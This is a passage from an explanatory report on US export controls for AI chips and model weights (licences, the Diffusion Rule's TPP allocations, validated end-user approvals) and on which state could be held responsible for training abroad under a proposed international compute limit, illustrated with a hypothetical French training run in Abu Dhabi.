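# Export Conditions on AI Chips and Responsibility for Training Abroad

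## Who could answer for AI training done abroad on exported chips

The US government controls which buyers abroad may have advanced AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. It often attaches export conditions, which are duties about where the chips go, who runs them and who may use them. Some researchers have separately proposed a compute limit, an international rule that would cap the computing power used to train AI models. States have not adopted one, but if they did, they would have to decide who is responsible for a training run that involves several countries. The state that allowed the chips to be exported would be one candidate, because its conditions give it some say over how the chips are used.

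Suppose a French company trained a model in Abu Dhabi in the spring of 2026. It rented computing power there from a US cloud company, which had brought Nvidia chips to its local data center under a US export licence. The case is hypothetical, but Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have both held US licences for AI chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Three states have four roles in this example: France is the developer's home state, the UAE hosts the data center, and the US is both the cloud company's home state and the state that licensed the chip exports.

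| Role | State in this case | Link to the training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exporting state | United States | The chips could not go to Abu Dhabi without its licence |
| Host state | UAE | The data center stands on its territory |
| Home state of the operator | United States | The company that runs the data center has its headquarters there |
| Home state of the developer | France | The company that trains the model has its headquarters there |

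The United States appears twice because it licensed the chip exports and because the company running the data center has its headquarters there. Only the licence would connect it to the training run if an Emirati company ran the data center, and only the headquarters would if the US company used Chinese chips.

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may regulate conduct, and two of them account for most of the entries in the table. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own people and companies even when they act abroad. So the UAE can base jurisdiction on territory, France on the developer's nationality, and the United States on the operator's nationality, which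 Richardson and colleagues call a "jurisdictional hook" into data centers abroad.

The exporting state's claim is less straightforward. The chips are outside its territory and their owner may be foreign, so their connection to that state is how they were made and the terms on which they were exported. Several governments can also claim authority over the same data center at once. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether any of those claims amounts to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

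### Training, inference and operations

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both take a great deal of arithmetic, and the usual measure of a training run is the total number of operations (additions and multiplications, abbreviated FLOP) it takes. An estimate of this total is the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds.

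An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand of them running at half that speed do 5 × 10^18 operations a second. If the French company ran that many at that speed for thirty days, its training run used about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

It is hard to tell from the chip alone which kind of work it did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, sorts AI chips into tiers by capability. Its top tier, which includes the H100, can handle training, fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training on a finished model) and inference, while weaker chips such as Nvidia's T4 can handle only inference. An exporting state that has licensed ten thousand H100s therefore knows what their owner could do with them, but to learn whether anybody trained a model, it needs information about their use from a source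 other than the shipping papers.

### Licences, re-exports and the origin of a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, maintains the list of controlled goods and decides on licence applications. A licence permits the shipment of specified goods to a specified recipient, and BIS can attach conditions to it.

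US authority over exported chips continues after delivery. A US licence can also be required for a re-export, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, or for a transfer between holders within the same foreign country. An operator in Abu Dhabi would therefore have to check US rules before moving its servers to Jakarta or selling them to a neighbour. Renting out time on the servers is a harder case, because the chips don't change location or owner.

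Many of these chips never enter the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them, using machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Other firms may build them into servers in Mexico or Malaysia and ship those directly to the buyer. "Chip origin" could mean any of these places.

US jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip can rest on the foreign direct product rule. As the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) explains, this rule concerns how a product was made, while the separate de minimis test concerns its share of controlled US content. A chip with hardly any American parts can therefore fall under the foreign direct product rule.

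The rule has eleven variants, including one for advanced computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* applies that variant only to chips that meet both of its tests.

The first test is about the product. The chip, or the computer containing it, must belong to a listed class of advanced items. It must also be the direct product of listed US technology or software, or be made in a plant that is itself such a product or that has a major piece of equipment that is. "Major" means essential to production, and testing equipment counts. The equipment can be made in the US or abroad, as long as it is a direct product of the listed US technology or software. Nearly every advanced AI chip passes this test because leading chipmakers depend on American design software and factory tools.

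The second test is about the destination. Under the November 2024 text, the sender must know that the chip is going either to a country in one of several groups, one of which then included the UAE, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. US export rules apply to a chip that meets both tests, and other provisions determine whether the shipment needs a licence.

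So the United States can be the exporting state for a chip shipped from Taipei. This matters for any treaty that would count chips by origin. Counting by place of manufacture would attribute most of the world's AI chips to Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state and which might be unable to join. Counting by licence would attribute chips to the United States, but the licensing rule depends on the destination as well as the product, so the same model of chip can be covered when shipped to one country and not when shipped to another. That works for a government trying to keep chips from particular buyers, but it is an awkward basis for a count meant to include every chip.

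Licensing arrangements also change quickly. The French company's run has to date from spring 2026 because by July the operator would have needed no licence. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE out of two of the country groups under stricter controls and into Country Group A:5, whose other members include NATO countries. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that US companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle may now receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence, as may G42 and its subsidiary Core42.

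The US government still chooses who can receive AI chips in the UAE. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a system that approves entities one by one and makes AI chips available only to those on the approved list. Because the government now approves companies in advance, it no longer has licence applications through which to review each batch of chips and set terms.

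The controls have moved the other way for companies with Chinese headquarters. BIS guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised on Mondaq, confirmed that advanced chips need a licence when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, even if the recipient is located elsewhere. The requirement dates from November 2023. US export licensing therefore already depends on a company's home state as well as on where the chips will be located.

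On 16 November 2026 BIS went further with a 132-page interim final rule on data centers abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere. The rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on US chips.

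A government that restricts chips to prevent certain training abroad has conceded that it has some influence over that training. If it later claimed that only the host country is responsible for what happens on exported chips, other states could point to that concession.

### Territory, provider and chip supplier

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) offers a way to examine how often these roles fall to different states. It divides "compute sovereignty," a loose term for a country's control over the computing power that AI needs, into three levels: the amount of AI computing power on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the vendors whose chips are inside. The paper surveys nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market.

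AI chips are spread fairly widely across countries. The survey found 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, connected data centers. Of these, 132 had AI chips, across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the countries of the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country with such a region, and South Africa the only African one. Twenty-four of the 33 countries had chips suitable for training, so at least that many could host a training run. The other nine had chips suitable only for inference.

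Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centers on their own soil run by domestically owned providers. Even fewer countries supply the chips, most of which come from Nvidia. Hawkins and colleagues classify chips by the vendor's nationality, so an Nvidia chip counts as American even though the factory is almost always in Taiwan. The data center in Abu Dhabi is therefore Emirati by territory but American by provider and chip vendor.

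These counts show where training is possible but give very little indication of how much could happen there. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that its survey method records which types of chip each region offers, but not how many. A compute limit would require those quantities, yet a region with a few racks of H100s counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The method also covers only public clouds, so it would miss a company or government training on its own private cluster.

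Richardson and colleagues get somewhat closer by weighting data centers by investment. Their dataset, collected through the third quarter of 2024, covers 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of value was 56%. Chinese companies' share of total value was 5%, probably an underestimate because public information on Chinese projects is poor.

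Monetary value is only a rough measure of computing power, and the American share of the sample may well be higher than 48%, because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects making up 36% of the value. Still, if responsibility for training followed the operator's nationality, the United States would be responsible for about half of this foreign capacity. The share would probably be much larger if responsibility followed the export licence, given how many of the chips are Nvidia's.

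### What a compute limit would count

The most detailed example of a compute limit is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

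The French company's run used 1.3 × 10^25 operations, thirteen times the ban's threshold. On ten thousand H100s, it would have passed that threshold in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low on purpose because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Several models already on the market exceed it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The thresholds could change later, partly because better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate they use.

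The coalition would enforce the agreement largely through the chips. It would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at half speed would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size could not do much training. Inspectors in the monitored facilities would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The plan uses export controls to keep chips from states that stay outside the agreement.

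Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and as of December 2026 no international compute limit is in force. Any question about how one would treat exported chips is therefore about the design of a proposed limit.

Much depends on whether the limit applies to each run, as in their draft, or to the total number of operations a state's training may use in, say, a year. Ten runs of 9 × 10^23 operations would each stay below a per-run cap of 10^24, though all would need approval. Together they would use 9 × 10^24 operations, so a state that had to count all ten would far exceed a total allowance of 5 × 10^24.

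The choice also affects how much depends on which state is held responsible. Under a cap on each run, the French company's model is illegal whichever state the run is attributed to, and states can argue only about who should have prevented it. Under an allowance, the attribution determines whether there is a violation at all. If the whole 1.3 × 10^25 counts against the UAE, the UAE has used more than twice its allowance of 5 × 10^24. If the total is divided equally among the UAE, the United States and France, each takes on about 4.3 × 10^24, and none of them has broken the rule if they did no other training that year.

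Counting a training run against a state in this way is "charging", which is easy to confuse with attribution. Under the law of state responsibility, the general rules on when a state is answerable for a breach of international law, attribution means treating conduct as the state's own act. The conduct of a state's army or ministries is treated this way. A private company's conduct ordinarily is not, and whether an export licence could change that depends on legal tests about instruction and control.

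A treaty can charge operations on certain chips to a particular state without any finding that the state carried them out. National greenhouse-gas inventories already work this way. They count a privately owned power station's emissions toward the country's total without implying that the government burned the coal.

An exporting state might also have to answer for its own acts or omissions. If a treaty required the United States to include a training cap in every chip licence, issuing a licence without one would breach the treaty, even if the training run in Abu Dhabi were attributable only to the UAE.

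## The Diffusion Rule's chip limits and data-center authorizations

In its last months, the Biden administration set up a system to decide in advance how much AI computing power most countries could import and which companies could run it. An October 2024 rule let data centers apply for standing approval to receive advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then set limits for each country outside a group of close allies, and for each approved company. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. But the rule's conditions for data centers were still in the regulations in late August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade rules. BIS had designed the kind of running tally of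 computing power by country that any treaty would need if it counted exported chips against the exporting state.

### Standing approval for data centers

A validated end user (VEU) is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. Until October 2024 the program covered only China and India. The rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) opened the program to data centers in any country where advanced AI chips required a licence, except countries under a US arms embargo. Either the data center or its supplier could apply. BIS expected only ten applications.

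Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it. They had to disclose any dealings with organisations on US sanctions and export blacklists, and describe their guards, cybersecurity, staff access, network and suppliers. They also had to submit a technology control plan stating how much computing power each intended use required. BIS could have used this plan to tell whether an applicant was preparing a data center for large training runs.

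The host government also had to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the chips would be used safely and securely. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments then decided, weighing factors such as the level of technology and the end customers, according to a release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024).

Approval came as a letter with conditions suited to the risks of the case. For example, BIS said a data center might have to bar people working for countries of concern, accept inspections by US officials, or agree not to give those countries computing power above a set threshold. The last condition comes close to a limit on training, but BIS didn't specify the threshold.

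Every six months the data center had to report what chips it held, when they had arrived and who had received them. It also had to describe how it was using its computing power, list its customers and describe what each customer used the computing power for. US officials could review these records on site. These reports might well have revealed the French company's run in Abu Dhabi, at least by listing a French customer that was renting ten thousand chips for training. They would not necessarily have revealed how much computation the run used, because the rule did not require the data center to report the number of operations or the running time.

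These conditions on chips abroad would last only as long as the US government chose to keep them. If BIS stopped requiring a licence for chips at a data center's location, the data center no longer had to obey the conditions on chips it had already received, although it remained liable for earlier violations. BIS could also revise, suspend or revoke an approval.

### Measuring chips in TPP

To limit computing power by country, BIS needed a unit that applied to different chip models. It used total processing performance (TPP), which it had already adopted to decide which chips to control. A chip's TPP is the peak number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number. A chip can process more numbers in the same time if they are shorter, but shorter numbers are less precise.

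For the H100, specifications compiled by Lockwood give a peak of 989.4 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,978.9 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic. The two routes lead to the same TPP:

- 989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830
- 1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,831

Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from looking twice as powerful just because its designers quote its speed on shorter numbers. TPP also excludes the doubled rates that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

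The Diffusion Rule's limits applied to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip had enough performance for its area. An H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not enforce the rule, but it kept using TPP. In January 2026 it eased its review of some chips for China with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200 (BIS, 2026). It also added a ceiling on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of the chip's memory, which TPP does not measure.

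TPP measures how fast a chip can compute, whereas a compute limit would apply to the total computation it has done. An H100 has the same TPP after a year of constant training as it did when new.

### A worldwide licence and three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, began by requiring a licence for shipments of advanced AI chips to every destination. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, replacing the list of destinations for AI chips with "worldwide". This would have removed one obstacle to counting chips by export licence, since US jurisdiction over a foreign-made chip would no longer have depended on where it was going.

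BIS then relaxed the requirement to different degrees for three groups of countries, which lawyers and journalists usually call tiers.

The most favoured group was the United States and eighteen allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. Companies there could generally buy any number of chips without a licence, but they had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group without permission.

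The data center, the buyer's headquarters and the buyer's ultimate parent all had to be in allied countries. A Swiss company's data center in Frankfurt would not have qualified, because Switzerland was not on the list of allied countries.

BIS kept its strict controls on Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of these, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would review licence applications for them with a presumption of denial. The same presumption applied to companies headquartered there, wherever they wanted to put the chips.

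Every other country was in the middle group, including the UAE, India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and some members of the European Union, such as Poland and Portugal. The new quantity limits applied to this group.

### The national allocation

Each country in the middle group had a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the country had used up its allocation, and after that its policy was to refuse them. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips stopped counting when they broke or when their owners lost, moved or resold them. The US chip industry's trade association criticised the allocations as part of a "country-by-country quota system" (SIA, 2025).

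The allocation equals about 49,900 H100s (790,000,000 ÷ 15,831), which agrees with Perkins Coie's rough figure of 50,000 high-end processors. For chips with twice the TPP, the number would have been half as large. Every country in the group had the same allocation, including India, with more than a billion people, and Iceland.

BIS called the allocation an "installed base" but planned to calculate it by adding up the TPP it had licensed to each destination. It would publish updates in aggregate. Each applicant had to state the total TPP of its order, apply separately for each country and attach a purchase order for the quantity it intended to buy. Licences for these chips would generally expire after a year. In late August 2026, the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still required licence applications to state TPP.

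The rule was less clear about which buyers used up a country's allocation. BIS's explanation applied the limit to buyers with headquarters outside the allied countries, so it would not have applied to an American company ordering chips for Brazil. The regulation itself applied the limit to any shipment to Brazil, but it also granted a presumption of approval to any buyer with headquarters in an allied country, so the American company's order fell under both provisions. A treaty that assigned chips to countries would also have to decide whether to do so by the chips' location or by their owner's nationality.

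A government in the middle group could obtain up to twice the allocation, or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with US national security interests. BIS would then add the country to a published list. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows no countries on the list in July 2025, but BIS had already announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The rule did not require governments to promise anything about how much training would take place on the chips.

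### Small orders

Buyers in the middle group could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company's combined orders from all suppliers, so a buyer could not raise it by ordering through several subsidiaries. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit and tell BIS when it reached the limit. Exporters had to notify BIS of any shipment above roughly 200 H100s.

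BIS described such quantities as well below what the most advanced AI models required, but the quantities were still large by the standard of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Running at half their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold for the draft's ban.

Small orders also didn't count toward a country's allocation, because BIS counted licensed chips and these needed no licence. Ten unrelated companies in one country, each ordering 1,700 H100s a year for three years, would have received 51,000 chips, slightly more than the country's allocation, and none would have counted toward it. BIS would have had notices of the shipments and could have added them up, but the rule gave it no reason to because it targeted large clusters rather than the totals a treaty would address.

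### Universal and national approval

Companies that wanted more chips in the middle group of countries could seek approval as a validated end user (VEU). The Diffusion Rule split the October 2024 data-center program into two authorizations, one universal and one national. For both, the company that owned the chips had to apply. If a different company operated them, it needed its own approval.

Universal approval was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country. A single authorization let the company build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. BIS undertook to decide on complete applications within 30 days where appropriate. In exchange, the company had to keep within ceilings on the location of its computing power, measured in TPP across all its parents and subsidiaries:

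- It could place no more than 25% outside the United States and the allied countries, so at least 75% had to stay inside them.
- It could place no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.
- A company with headquarters in the United States could place no more than 50% outside the United States.

Take an invented American company, Larkspur Cloud, which owns a million H100s.

| Location | H100s | Share of fleet |
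| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 520,000 | 52% |
| Japan | 130,000 | 13% |
| Germany | 110,000 | 11% |
| UAE | 80,000 | 8% |
| India | 60,000 | 6% |
| Brazil | 50,000 | 5% |
| Malaysia | 50,000 | 5% |

Larkspur has 48% of its chips outside the United States, which is within the 50% limit. Japan and Germany are allied countries, so only the 24% in the UAE, India, Brazil and Malaysia counts toward the 25% limit, which Larkspur also meets. But 8% of its chips are in the UAE, which exceeds the 7% ceiling for a single country.

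Larkspur could comply by moving 10,000 chips from the UAE to Brazil, after giving BIS 60 days' notice. It could also leave them where they were and install about 143,000 more in the United States, so that the 80,000 chips in the UAE would be 7% of a larger fleet. The ceilings controlled how a company divided its chips between countries but did not limit its total. A company could therefore expand its training capacity in the UAE indefinitely as long as it grew fast enough elsewhere.

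Even at 7%, Larkspur could have kept 70,000 H100s in the UAE, more than the national allocation for ordinary licences. Ten companies of its size could have kept 700,000 there, because the ceilings applied to each company separately and the rule set no overall maximum for a country.

National approval was for companies that could not obtain universal approval, such as an Emirati data-center operator, although companies from allied countries could also apply. Each approval covered one country and capped the company's chips there at a set amount of computing power rather than a percentage. The cap began at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025, rose to about 1.58 billion by the end of that year and 4.27 billion by the end of 2026, and stopped at 5.064 billion for 2027.

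Dividing these figures by 15,825, almost exactly the TPP of an H100, gives round numbers for every period: 40,000 chips at the start, 100,000 at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS probably set the caps in H100s and then converted them to TPP. The final cap let one approved company hold more than six times the allocation that ordinary buyers in its country had to share. An approved company's chips did not count toward the national allocation, and several companies in the same country could each have a full cap.

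BIS explained that it based these numbers on what training requires. It had studied the size of the clusters needed to train the largest models and how fast they were likely to grow, and set the caps about 12 months behind. The schedule was meant to keep clusters in the middle group a generation behind the leaders, and it would have allowed eight times as many chips in 2027 as at the start of 2025. A fixed compute limit, by contrast, would not rise with the size of the leading models.

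### Duties of the approved companies

Approval came with duties, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out in the nineteen paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of its regulations. Many of these duties concern Chinese influence over the data center or theft from it.

Data centers had to meet the physical and digital security standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Owners also had to detect tampering with the chips and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing them. BIS postponed the main security and staffing standards until January 2026.

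Staffing rules covered everyone who could enter a data center without an escort. The company had to exclude people on US sanctions lists and anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. Former employees of private companies from those countries needed extra checks. The company also had to run a program to detect threats from its own staff.

The supply-chain rules required companies to show that they did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from firms headquartered in embargoed countries. Companies had to report all but very small investments and loans from those countries and tell BIS about joint ventures with firms based there. They also needed a shipment plan to protect new chips on the way to the data center, and had to report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. They had to dispose of old chips in a way BIS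 could verify.

A few duties concerned how the chips were used. The company had to ensure that nobody used them for the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries, or for censorship and unlawful surveillance. The supplement also restricted training the largest models in the middle group of countries, a limit tied to the rule's separate control on model weights, the trained parameters of a model.

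Twice a year the company had to report to BIS, for each facility, the type and number of chips that it and its parents and subsidiaries had bought, moved, installed, lost, damaged or sold. A company seeking national approval also had to explain how it could verify that its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between them and secure servers nearby. BIS could audit records and facilities, and a company that broke the rules could lose its approval in one country or everywhere.

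The Diffusion Rule required much more detail about chips than the October 2024 program did, but less about how they were used. Reports under the earlier program had to describe how the data center was using its computing power and what each customer did with it. The Diffusion Rule dropped both requirements. Companies with national approval still had to list their customers, but companies with universal approval did not.

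The rule would still have produced some evidence of use, because companies had to keep usage logs, retain compliance records for five years and show them to BIS on request. Investigators might have been able to reconstruct a training run from such logs, but nobody had to do so routinely. BIS bound itself not to add requirements beyond the nineteen paragraphs when it granted universal approval, so it would have had to change the rule before it could require Larkspur to report the operations in each training run as a condition of that approval. For national approval, BIS could add requirements depending on the risks of the location.

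### Whose account the chips went on

The route a chip took decided what BIS measured it against.

| Route | Limit on quantity, in H100s | Counted against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exception for allied countries | None | Nothing |
| Small-order exception | About 1,700 a year | The buyer |
| Ordinary licence in the middle group | About 50,000 for 2025–2027 | The destination country |
| National approval | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | The company's chips in that country |
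| Universal approval | A share of the company's fleet | The company's chips worldwide |

The French company's ten thousand H100s amount to about 158 million TPP. If an Emirati operator had imported them under an ordinary licence, they would have taken up a fifth of the UAE's allocation. If the operator had held national approval, they would have used about 8% of its own cap for the first quarter of 2026. In the data center of an American company the size of Larkspur, they would have made up 1% of the company's fleet. Neither the United States nor France, the developer's home state, would have appeared in any of these calculations.

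The entries would also have been the same whether the French company trained for thirty days or three hundred, or left the chips idle, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to use the system to enforce a compute limit. A national allocation of 50,000 H100s running at half speed does 2.5 × 10^19 operations a second. In a single cluster, the chips would take about 46 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. Over a full year they would do almost 8 × 10^26. BIS intended the allocation for models "short of the frontier", but limiting the number of chips could not guarantee that, because the outcome would also have depended on whether the chips were together and how long they ran.

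TPP can at least give an upper bound on computation. Dividing a chip's TPP by 16 gives its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplying that by the length of a period gives the most operations it could have done in that time. For the national allocation, this is about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year. Real use would be well below this, and some of it would be inference, so a state held responsible for the maximum would want better evidence of how the chips were used.

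The count of chips was also incomplete. It left out chips exported before 2025, and BIS exempted chips that manufacturers were holding while they built or stored equipment for later sale. BIS also set no overall limit on sales to allied countries, where a buyer's certificate went to BIS only if the buyer's chips totaled at least 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. A treaty would have to cover those countries, since they could train large models as readily as any others.

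Even with these gaps, BIS had the main parts of an accounting system: a common unit, a total for each country and reports from the largest owners. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025), a notice to exporters, assigned a code to each of the two kinds of approval so that the government's export-filing system could record shipments under them separately. Officials could have used these to estimate how much computing power the United States had allowed into, say, the UAE.

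The Diffusion Rule's chip allocations were limits that the United States placed on others under its own law, and it could change them without asking another government. BIS planned to review them every year with the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The United States had no allocation of its own, and the 50% rule pushed American companies to keep computing power at home, where no limit applied. When the rule called for a promise between governments, the host state made it. To double its allocation, the UAE would have had to give assurances, and a company's national approval depended on an arrangement between its government and Washington. If the UAE withdrew from that arrangement, BIS could revoke the approval, but the rule gave the UAE no corresponding claim against the United States over what American companies trained in Abu Dhabi.

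## US controls that reach foreign training, model weights and cloud access

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS put export controls on both the chips used to train models and the weights, or trained parameters, of finished models. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without training it, and a copy can be sent across a border over the internet. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

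BIS never enforced the control on model weights, and it deleted the classification on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control is still relevant to who should be responsible for foreign training, because through it BIS claimed authority over models that foreign companies would train in foreign data centers. The rule that deleted the classification also claimed authority over the renting of chips abroad.

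### Weights trained abroad on controlled chips

BIS listed the weights under a new classification, 4E091. It covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would have presumed approval for the United States and the eighteen allied countries and denial everywhere else, according to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*.

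A special foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, this applied if the weights came from a "complete plant" outside the United States, or from a "major component" of one. In effect, BIS treated the data center as a factory and the weights as its output, applying the same reasoning it used for chips. The United States has authority over a chip made in Taiwan because American tools help to make it, and the rule would have extended that authority to a model trained on the chip in Abu Dhabi.

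The French company's run used 1.3 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth of the threshold, so its weights would have been outside the control even if BIS had enforced the rule. If the company had instead rented 40,000 H100s and run them at half their peak speed, they would have done 2 × 10^19 operations a second and passed the 10^26 threshold on the fifty-eighth day.

| Run in Abu Dhabi | Operations | Weights | Covered by 4E091? |
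| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100s for 30 days | 1.3 × 10^25 | Unpublished | No |
| 40,000 H100s for 57 days | 9.8 × 10^25 | Unpublished | No |
| 40,000 H100s for 60 days | 1.04 × 10^26 | Unpublished | Yes |
| 40,000 H100s for 60 days | 1.04 × 10^26 | Published | No |
| Equally fast chips with no link to US technology, for 60 days | 1.04 × 10^26 | Unpublished | No |

In the one case that 4E091 covered, the French company could have trained its model without asking BIS, and would have needed permission only to move the weights afterwards. Moving them to France would probably have been easy, because BIS presumed approval for France and the rule had a licence exception for allied countries, which ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* lists as License Exception AIA. If an Emirati developer had applied to copy identical weights to its own servers in India, BIS would have presumed denial.

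Either developer could also have left the weights in Abu Dhabi and sold access to the model over the internet. Because the weights would not have moved, there would probably have been no export to license, even with customers worldwide.

Publishing the weights would also have ended the control. A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could have put them online for everyone. BIS was following a general principle of US export law, which does not control published information. There would be no reason for a compute limit to treat published and unpublished models differently, because a training run uses the same number of operations whatever the developer does with the weights.

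A foreign company's American subsidiary could pay a cloud provider in the United States to train a model, then pass the weights to its parent. The provider is not exporting the weights when it hands them to the subsidiary, because they stay in the country. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS therefore added this arrangement to its list of "red flags", warning signs that a supplier should look into before going ahead.

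### Authority over a model and responsibility for its training

4E091 would have given the US government a say over where models went. Governments don't usually have that kind of control over what is made with exported equipment. If a company sells machine tools to a foreign car factory, for example, its government usually has no say over where the cars go. Control over the model would have connected the US to the French company's run more closely than the chip sale alone, and a treaty's drafters could reasonably consider that when deciding which states to charge for training.

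A state can regulate conduct without being responsible for it. France can prosecute a French company for bribing an official in Brazil, but that doesn't make France responsible for the bribe. Many states claim authority over conduct abroad because they want to stop it. If claiming authority made a state answerable for whatever it failed to stop, governments would have a good reason not to claim it, and training runs abroad would then have one fewer regulator.

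4E091 also required a licence only after the developer had finished the run, or at least enough of it to produce weights worth moving. BIS could have kept the weights out of India, but it could not have undone the training operations, which are what a compute limit counts. The risk of being refused a licence might have discouraged some developers from training in Abu Dhabi, but it would have done little to discourage those who planned to run the model there or publish it.

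The chip restrictions already make it hard for the US government to maintain that training abroad is not its concern, and 4E091 made it harder. The government can still argue that it lacked the means to prevent a particular training run, and that argument would be stronger because BIS never enforced 4E091.

### The threshold and the models of 2026

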